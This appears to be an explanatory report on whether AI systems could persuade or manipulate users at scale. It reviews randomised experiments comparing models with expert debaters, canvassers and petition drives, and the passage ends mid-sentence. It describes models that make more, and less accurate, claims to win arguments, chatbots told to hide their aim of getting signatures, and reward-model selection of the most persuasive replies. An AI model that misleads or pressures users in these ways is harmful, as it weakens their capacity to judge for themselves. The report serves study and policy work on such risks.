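# Could AI systems become charismatic enough to manipulate their users at scale, and how would one measure it?

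## What persuasive charisma would mean in an AI system

The study of AI persuasion concerns how much conversations with artificial intelligence change what people believe and do. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. Companies offer them mainly as assistants or companions. Assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions and carry out tasks. Companions, such as Replika, offer company, and many users come to treat them as friends or partners. Users can come to like and trust both kinds, and people tend to listen to those they like and trust. Researchers and lawmakers therefore ask whether such systems could steer large numbers of users against their own judgment, and what evidence would show it.

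Persuasion, manipulation and emotional attachment are easy to confuse. A good encyclopedia article changes readers' minds without manipulating them, and people can love a pet that has no influence on their political views.

### Persuasion, manipulation and a fitness coach

Persuasion here means changing a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in much the same way and gives a fitness coach as an example. Suppose the coach's client wants to cancel her membership and the coach wants her to stay.

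If the coach shows her good evidence that exercise protects her health, and she finds that it stands up, that is rational persuasion: relevant facts, sound reasons, trustworthy evidence. If the coach shames her about her body until she signs, that is manipulation, which El-Sayed and colleagues define as exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. If the coach invents a price rise that starts tomorrow, that is deception, a special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately plants a false belief. And if the coach threatens to publish her medical notes unless she renews, that is coercion. It falls outside persuasion altogether, because a person can at least in theory resist persuasion, and the threat leaves her no real choice. (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which sets out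 a Google DeepMind test, draws nearly the same lines.)

A real coach may cite the health evidence and shame the client in the same conversation, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice. The distinction also doesn't depend on whether the person ends up better off. The client who renews out of shame may get fitter, but the coach has still manipulated her. Rational persuasion can also cause harm, as when someone gives good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

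Suppose the coach does none of this. The coach is delightful and remembers the client's daughter's name, and the client renews because she would hate to disappoint such a nice person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, and the first is charm. Yet none of the main philosophical accounts fits charm well. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but the client knows that she likes her coach, and if every non-rational influence counted as manipulation, dressing up for a job interview would too. Others define it as trickery, but the coach can charm the client without tricking her.

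Accounts that treat manipulation as a form of pressure fit persuasive charisma somewhat better. In 1986, Faden, Beauchamp and King described a physician who makes clear that a refusal will be upsetting. The patient remains unconvinced about the drug but agrees to take it for the sake of the relationship. People fear something similar from a chatbot that a user has grown fond of.

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, says that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation, so this report uses a working definition: persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through deception, guilt or false urgency. Charm alone does not meet this definition, but it starts to when it stops the client from weighing the question at all, or when the coach teaches her to doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the coach's. The encyclopedia also lists this last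 tactic.

Software raises a further problem, because most definitions written for humans require intent. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasive LLMs, notes that concepts such as intention and belief do not apply straightforwardly to these systems. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, drop the requirement and count any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want to convince him of that. Leaving intent out also makes measurement easier, because an experimenter can observe what a model wrote and what the user did next, but not any intent behind the text.

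### Charisma, and the difference between a message and its source

The German sociologist Max Weber, who brought the word "charisma" into social science in the early twentieth century, used it to explain a kind of authority. People may obey a ruler because custom demands it, because the law gives the office its powers, or because they believe the ruler is an exceptional person. Weber called the third kind of authority charismatic. It depends on followers seeing the leader as exceptional, whether or not an outsider would agree, and it fades if the leader keeps failing to deliver. The concept can therefore be applied to a chatbot by looking at how its users treat it, without settling whether it has a personality.

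Psychologists have since extended the idea of charisma from prophets and warlords to ordinary people. Tskhay and colleagues, in *Charisma in Everyday Life* (2018), built the General Charisma Inventory, a questionnaire of six statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Three statements measure influence (having a presence in a room, being able to influence people, and knowing how to lead a group), and three measure affability (making people feel comfortable, smiling often, and getting along with anyone). A text chatbot can't smile or have a presence in a room, though a voice or an animated face might supply something close. Making people comfortable and getting along with anyone carry over directly to text, the latter perhaps to excess, because a chatbot can stay polite for as long as the user wants to talk.

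Because one item on such a scale already asks about influence, finding that high scorers influence people would prove little. John Antonakis, who studies leadership, has criticized much of the research on charisma for this kind of circularity. In *Charisma: An Ill-Defined and Ill-Measured Gift* (2016), Antonakis and colleagues proposed defining charisma by the signals a leader sends that appeal to values, use symbols and carry emotion. Researchers can count these signals in a speech before anyone measures its effect. They include metaphors, stories, contrasts, rhetorical questions, expressions of moral conviction and ambitious goals, along with tone of voice, facial expression and gesture. A language model can produce all the verbal signals on request, and a voice system can add the tone.

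But metaphors and rhetorical questions are part of the message and can be read aloud by anyone, while the client's fondness for her coach concerns the source. Burtell and Woodside take this division from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who in 1953 separated the communicator (how trustworthy they seem, what they appear to want, which groups they belong to) from the content of the communication and the predispositions of the audience. If two coaches read the client the same sentence about heart disease and she renews with only one of them, the difference is due to the source.

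From here on, "persuasive charisma" means the influence a source has because people like, trust or defer to it, beyond what the reasons it gives justify. Attachment is a stronger and narrower bond than liking. Someone who is attached to another seeks closeness to them, feels distress at separation, and turns to them for comfort and security.

The phrase "beyond what its reasons warrant" in that definition is hard to apply, because a good track record is itself a reason. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, imagines an assistant that gives correct answers about daily life, where the user can check them. The user then starts asking it questions whose answers they can't check, and eventually lets it filter the news. This trust is sensible at first. It reflects charisma to the extent that the user would keep deferring after the advice turned bad, which a researcher can try to test. It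 is harder to hold the message constant while varying the source, because making a chatbot warmer also changes its words and perhaps its arguments.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the numbers in this field come from randomised experiments. In the basic design, participants read a claim, such as that their city should close its centre to cars, and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group talks for several minutes with a model instructed to argue for the claim. The control group talks with the model about something unrelated, or does not talk with it at all. Then everyone rates the claim again.

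Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 58 in the treatment group and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The control group's one-point rise is the change to expect without the persuasive conversation, so the conversation's effect is 8 − 1 = 7 percentage points (pp). Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it makes the groups alike on average at the start, including in age, politics and stubbornness, so they differ systematically only in the conversation.

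Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers typically vary within a group. If the SD is about 28 points, an effect of 7 percentage points (pp) is 0.25 SD. When the outcome is an action, 1 pp means one person in a hundred. If 12% of the treatment group and 9% of the control group sign a petition, the effect is 3 pp.

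An average effect of 7 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by 7 points or that one person in ten moved by 70. It also looks the same whether the model used honest evidence or lies, so efficacy alone cannot show manipulation. Hovland and colleagues already worried that people may seem persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour, and Barnes notes that what people profess right after a conversation isn't necessarily what they believe. For the question of charisma, the worst limitation is that participants usually meet the model as strangers, and ten minutes gives them enough time for an argument but little time to form a friendship.

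### Early forecasts, and a reason to doubt them

The worry that AI would become unusually good at persuasion is older than ChatGPT. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists six kinds of tool, including news feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader on what to say next. The post, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also published, is labelled "speculation". Kokotajlo expected slow progress, with defences improving as well, and a moderate decline in how well societies reason together. He argued that even this was worth taking seriously because persuasion does not have to be perfect to matter, and a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed would already be a big deal.

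Barnes was more specific and described three scenarios that one could check. In the most extreme, a person is warned that an AI avatar may lie and try to manipulate them, then talks with it for as long as they like. They have about an even chance of coming away trusting it above every other source for at least the next few days. In another, an AI companion forms an emotional bond with its user over some months and then sways the user's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would. The third scenario is a trusted assistant. Barnes estimated a 15% chance that the avatar would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and a 30% chance for each of the other two, but called these "very made-up numbers".

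Barnes's reasoning has held up better than the numbers. Barnes argues that existing persuasion is weak partly because personal attention is scarce. Canvassers get only a few minutes at the door, far less than the years a spouse has. If people spend enough time with AI systems, the effects could be large even if no single conversation is more persuasive than one with a human. Practising persuasion would also be cheap. For $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute chats with the system and report their opinions afterwards.

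Barnes also gave serious reasons for doubt. Evolution should have left humans hard to manipulate, since gullible ancestors would have fared badly. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The measurable effects of propaganda that Barnes found were mostly small, about 1 to 2 percentage points of the vote.

In 2023, Burtell and Woodside described an existing product, the Chinese companion chatbot Xiaoice. Microsoft first developed it, and it reached 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. According to its makers' own study, its sessions averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with nine in text chats between humans. Burtell and Woodside expected such systems to combine the reach of advertising with the intimacy of a relationship. For example, a virtual partner might ask a user what they thought of last night's debate, then cast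 gentle doubt on one candidate.

In October of that year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the idea to a much larger audience with a post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, but he gave no evidence and did not say what would count as superhuman persuasion. Two years later, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman described a less dramatic fear, that one model the whole world talks to "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade.

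Another economist, Bryan Caplan, put that reply more bluntly on the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2023. He said the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him take his own life, because "words don't work that way." The host, Rob Wiblin, agreed.

Caplan is surely right about spells. Kokotajlo's list included something similar, a message that would make its target adopt a belief or change sides, but he presumed that it would work only on other AIs. But Caplan's objection hardly applies to small effects on very large numbers of people. A shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million users is a million people, none of whom need have acted out of character. Rival human campaigns push in opposite directions and partly cancel each other out. A single model with the same slant in every conversation would face no such opposition inside the chat, which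 makes Altman's later version of the worry harder to dismiss than the 2023 post.

Whether AI systems could manipulate users at scale depends on their ability to persuade, the power they gain from users' attachment, and their reach. Reach is the easiest to establish. Altman told Cowen in October 2025 that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, although most conversations presumably give a model little opportunity to influence anyone. Many randomised experiments now measure the ability to persuade. There is far less evidence on attachment, and on whether people who have grown fond of a chatbot give its arguments more weight than they would give the same arguments from a stranger.

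## Political persuasion experiments: what makes AI persuasive, and how it compares with experts

AI's ability to persuade strangers is the best-measured part of the question, and many of the most precise figures come from two linked sets of British experiments. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. They report 76,977 participants across three experiments, but this counts some people more than once, and there were 42,357 individuals. Participants rated a position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The 707 positions were politically balanced and covered subjects such as housing, immigration and public-sector strikes. Participants earned their fee after two turns but continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes, so the task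 evidently held their interest.

Reading a static message produced about two thirds of the persuasive effect of a conversation, even though the message couldn't respond to readers or build rapport with them. A 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, raised participants' agreement by 6.1 pp compared with the control group, and talking with the same model added another 2.9 pp. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message raised agreement by 6.9 pp and the conversation added another 3.6 pp.

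### Size, training, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant. They measured size by the amount of computation used in a model's initial training on text. Commercial models are hard to compare by size because each company then does its own undisclosed post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves toward users. The researchers therefore gave the same chat training to a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Among these, ten times more computation was associated with 1.8 pp more persuasion. Among the commercial models, the estimate was only 0.3 pp, and its margin of error easily included zero.

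A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o suggests how much post-training affects persuasiveness. The March 2025 version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though both are thought to be the same size. The researchers' best-fitting curve predicts that a hundredfold increase in computation beyond the leading models of the time would add only 3.2 percentage points. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

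The researchers also tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which meant further training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The gain was only 0.3 pp, which could easily be chance.

The second method used a reward model, a separate program that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, and the change of opinion that followed each one, to predict from a partial conversation how much the person's opinion would change. At every turn of a live chat, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of two open models made by Meta by 2.3 pp, from a baseline of 7.3 pp, without changing the models themselves. With this method, the smaller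 one, Llama 3.1 8B, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding about 0.6 percentage points to 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selecting among them to make much difference. Still, the small model's result suggests that watching a handful of large companies may not be enough to contain persuasive AI. The small model's system needed fewer than 60,000 practice chats, while Barnes had in 2021 imagined a developer paying for 30 million.

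To compare styles of argument, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use many facts and pieces of evidence, to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to begin by drawing out the participant's own views, a technique known as deep canvassing. The instruction to use facts worked best. Its effect was 10.6 pp, 27% more than the 8.3 pp from the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. A charming human persuader would probably also listen first and look for common values, so this result counts against the idea that charm explains AI persuasion. It isn't decisive because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, sympathetic listening may work less well when people think the listener is a machine.

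Giving models personal data made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written explanation, and some also received nine further details, including age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 pp to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no method added more than 1 pp. This is a reason to doubt that tailoring political messages to personal profiles makes them irresistible, a common fear since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But these were short profiles collected a few minutes earlier, and an AI companion might learn much more about a user over months of conversation.

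### More claims, and more false ones

The instruction to use facts led the researchers to measure information density (called claim density in their later work), which is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. A statement about how many homes Britain built last year counts, but "Britain should build more homes" doesn't, because it is an opinion. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

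Changes that increased the number of claims also tended to increase persuasion. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

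Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, in one experiment, the share fell from 70% to 56%. The reward model also made the open models 2.2 percentage points less accurate, though it hadn't been trained to prefer falsehoods. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

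The experiments suggest that lying doesn't make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one large open model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers a simpler explanation for why persuasive models make inaccurate claims. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones and start using weaker material.

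The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an average effect of 15.9 percentage points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conditions, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition. A developer who was only trying to make a system convincing could therefore build one that misleads people a great deal. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, that could count as manipulation even though nobody meant to deceive.

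### Which models persuade best

The advantage of asking for facts does not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. They used two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower in-state college fees for illegal immigrants, and counted how many people switched between supporting a policy and not supporting it. This scale differs from the British one, so the results aren't directly comparable.

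In the second experiment, from November 2025, the models argued against whatever view the participant already held. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of participants to the other side, OpenAI's GPT-5 moved 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 moved 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 moved 11.8%. These averages have wide margins of error, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are too close to rank. But Claude also came first and Grok broadly last in the first experiment, which included some older models. In the British experiments with human experts, described below, another Claude model was consistently the most persuasive.

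Chen and colleagues compared the fact-heavy instruction used by Hackenburg's team with a plain request to persuade. The fact-heavy instruction raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 people in a hundred and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but it nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0. With the plain request, GPT-5 was about as persuasive as Claude was with the fact-heavy instruction. A ranking of models can depend on a sentence or two of instructions, so a safety test that uses only one prompt could badly underrate how persuasive a model is.

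To find out why, they had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Urging the participant to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a representative, had the strongest association with a change of mind. Citing named sources and numbers had almost no association, and arguing back and hedging were both associated with smaller changes. These results may not mean that agreeableness persuades, because the causation could run the other way. A chatbot has more to rebut when someone resists, and more chance to suggest a phone call when someone is starting to agree. The ratings don't directly contradict the British finding about claims, since a sentence can be checkable without citing a source or a number.

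In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with campaign advertising. On immigration, the chatbots moved 20.3 people in a hundred and a video of a human advocate moved 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated the advertisement's effect by adjusting a figure from an earlier study. This gave 5.9 for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The comparison may matter to campaigns, but it isn't a fair test of persuasive skill, because the videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the typical conversation ran to seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot.

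### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by having humans and AI systems persuade people through the same chat window. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants on the receiving end. The paper first appeared in June 2026 and now includes a follow-up from September. Participants chatted by text with a partner for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI system. The AI systems included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to use facts. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

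The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders, three of them chosen for skill or experience. The baseline group was 132 ordinary online workers. The second group was 87 of the best performers from a tournament in which 1,154 people competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. The third was 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters could choose the ten policy issues they expected to argue best, and were paid for about eight hours of research. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The top performers in every group except the baseline could win up to £1,000.

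| Human persuaders | Average effect on opinions (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the ordinary workers did, so skill and preparation clearly make a difference. But AI was more persuasive than every group on all ten issues. Its lead was largest among people who began by disagreeing, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the subject.

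Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 pp, 4 pp below the AI average for those experiments. This estimate is deliberately conservative because the method pulls extreme scores towards the group average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 people scored significantly above the AI average, but if all of them were exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would produce about 16 such scores. The analysis therefore did not identify an exceptional human persuader, though one may exist.

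In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 percentage point, which could be chance.

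### Slowing the AI to human speed

The debaters had learned to imitate the AI's style, but they could not match its speed or message length. In the first experiment, they wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a handicapped AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one.

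Some models kept exceeding the requested word count and others fell short, so the researchers adjusted the request every day so that the final average would meet the target. Suppose the target is 50 words, and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The remaining 60% must then average (50 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or about 43 words, so 43 becomes the new request.

When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the coached debaters, its 4.1 pp lead over them fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 pp. The unrestricted AI beat the handicapped AI by 4.2 pp, almost exactly its lead over the debaters.

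The number of claims each persuader made may explain these differences. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the handicapped AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was. After accounting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Word count predicted persuasion less well, so length alone doesn't explain the results.

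But the handicap changed several things at once, and the number of claims doesn't fully explain the results. The coached debaters' 54% increase was 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies they made fewer than five in total. The handicapped AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the returns to extra claims diminish steeply, or the debaters made better use of each one. To settle this, a researcher would need to vary the number of claims at random while holding speed and length fixed.

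It's also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case must be strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. The difference matters because the first two are compatible with ordinary reasoning, while the third is a mental shortcut. A system that exploited that shortcut would be close to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

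Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion from manipulation by asking whether people receive reasons they can inspect and reject. By that standard, 37 claims in 14 minutes is a problem even if every one is true, because the recipient has only about 23 seconds per claim to read it, inspect it and reply. The messages are also several times longer than a person would send.

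Participants were poor at telling when their partner had made inaccurate claims. After each conversation they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", but this rating was barely related to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion, and with the feeling of having learned a lot, as accurate ones were.

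These results don't prove that AI persuades by deceiving people. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. But the results do mean that asking users whether a chatbot misled them is a poor way to find out, and that accuracy depends mostly on the companies that build and deploy the models.

### Where this leaves charisma

Participants' ratings of the handicapped AI for strong arguments and for teaching them something each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while its ratings for making them feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by between 6 and 7. This suggests that AI had not won through personal appeal. The handicapped AI also seemed more human to participants, by 7.5 points, even though it was less persuasive, so a more humanlike manner was not enough to make up for the lost information.

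By their own account, the human persuaders leaned less on facts in 71% of their conversations than on telling stories, appealing to the other person's values, or asking open questions and listening closely. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI still led by 6.0 pp. Antonakis and colleagues count expressions of conviction among the signals of charisma, but emphatic language doesn't explain the AI's lead, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did. It did, however, hedge less.

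The AI's measured advantage over humans therefore seems to come mainly from the volume of information, with warmth playing a smaller part, if any. This conclusion covers only the advantage. The handicapped AI still moved people by nearly 10 percentage points, and the experiments can't show how much of that depended on participants liking it. Enjoyment and the sense of being understood did fall along with persuasion, so rapport may have contributed modestly.

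The more serious difficulty, which most persuasion experiments share, is that the participants had chosen to take part for pay and were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to human persuaders whom people already know and trust, such as friends or doctors. Similarly, participants who didn't know whether they were talking to an AI could hardly have had the trust that regular users may have built up in a familiar assistant.

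Voice and physical presence were also missing, which may have hurt the canvassers more than the AI because part of a canvasser's skill might lie in a smile or a well-timed pause. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies that found only small gains from video over text in political messages. It would therefore be rash to assume that the canvassers would have won face to face, though these studies don't settle the question.

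### Giving money away

Participants can report a change of opinion by moving a slider, which costs them nothing, and other research by the same group suggests that changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in action. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave participants in their fourth experiment a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

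Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p and a conversation with Claude by about 21p. Claude persuaded more people to give and drew larger gifts from those who did. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and rated it higher on all seven persuasive techniques that the researchers asked about. These higher ratings across the board may partly reflect people thinking better of whoever has just convinced them. Because participants gave the ratings afterwards, the ratings can't show whether people donated because they found Claude charismatic or liked it more because it had convinced them.

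In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be poor evidence about ordinary donations. This objection is fair, because giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a real choice but one that hardly anyone needs to think hard about, and canvassers usually seek far more. Linch accepts that AI won these contests but guesses that its persuasive ability, broadly understood, is still between that of an average person and that of an average professional, because little AI persuasion is visible in the world so far. This is weak evidence about ability, however, since a system can be very persuasive and still have few chances to persuade anyone.

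### Ten months later

The two sets of experiments found rather different results for how long the persuasive effect lasts. In the first, Hackenburg's team contacted people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a second follow-up, asking people from the three opinion experiments to rate the same issues again. The 2,782 who did so had typically had their conversation ten months earlier. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp immediately after the conversation to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead was down to 1.5 pp. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how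 much they gave.

About 85% of the AI's effect on opinions had therefore disappeared. Still, it is remarkable that any effect survived from a 15-minute typed conversation. The remaining effect also makes it harder to argue that participants had just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would remember which answer that was most of a year later. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the true remaining effect could plausibly be between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points.

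Judging by these figures, a conversation in the last week before a vote would help a political campaign far more than one held months earlier. For an assistant or companion, the effect of repeated conversations matters more. Each new conversation might restore the effect that had faded, or people might tire of the same arguments and learn to discount them. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research.

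## Real petitions: opinions and actions move separately

Apart from the donations, the effects described so far are changes in how people answered a question. Someone may come to agree more strongly with electoral reform and still never act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore had language models ask British adults to sign real petitions. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, some of whom took part more than once.

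Each participant received one of eight petitions at random. Two petitions changed between the experiments, making ten in total, all from established charities or campaign groups. One, from Compassion in World Farming, sought to end the suffering of mother pigs, and another, from Refugee Action, sought to let asylum seekers work. Participants first rated their support for the petition and the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. About four in five then talked with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest, the control group, talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes.

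### What counted as signing

After the conversation, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to sign. To be counted as having signed, those who said yes had to open a signing page, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click "Sign this petition". They could stop at any point. The signatures went to the real campaigns.

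This makes signing better evidence than a rating, because it costs participants some privacy and probably means more email.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 pp in September and by 19.7 pp in March. About 14,000 people were in the treatment groups, so the experiments gave the campaigns well over 2,000 extra signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions and found that their own effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although the earlier studies varied a great deal.

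It isn't clear why the effect was larger in March, because the models, the petitions and most of the instructions had changed. The new instructions probably don't explain the whole increase, because one instruction used in both experiments, to give facts about the issue, also had a larger effect in March, up from about 12 percentage points to about 16.

The September experiment included three other tests of behaviour:

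- Participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any part of it to the organisation. The conversations raised the average donation by 8p.
- They could raise more money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The conversations added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p.
- At the end they could switch the money to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The conversations made them 11.3 pp more likely to stay with the original organisation.

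The clicking result was no longer statistically significant without one petition, about child poverty. So there is much better evidence that a short conversation can get people to do something quick than that it can get them to make an effort.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

The September experiment tested five models with three kinds of instruction each, making 15 versions of the persuasive conversation. For each version, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, so how much a version changed opinions was a poor guide to how many extra signatures it collected. In March, when the researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

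These correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individual people, so people who support a petition may well be more likely to sign it. But knowing which version changed the most minds did little to predict which one produced the most signatures.

However, correlations based on 15 and eight points are very uncertain. By the usual approximation, the September result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the March result with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on signing were also fairly similar across versions, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The experiments didn't find a link, but they can't rule out a fairly strong one.

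The results for the fact-giving instruction are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on a correlation across so few data points. In September, this instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. But it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the random instructions. In March, it was again among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures.

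Participants' reports fit this pattern. The more people said they had learned from a version, the more it tended to change opinions, with correlations of 0.87 in September and 0.85 in March. The correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

The number of claims seemed to explain AI's lead in the contests with debaters, but those contests measured opinions, so the same explanation may not hold for actions. When Claude later competed with canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues had it explain what a donation would achieve, and cited the petition experiments as their reason.

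### Eight strategies for getting people to act

If facts about the issue don't explain the signatures, something else must. In March, Hackenburg and colleagues took eight strategies from research on persuasion and gave each to about 1,000 participants' conversations. For the petition about pigs, they might have worked like this:

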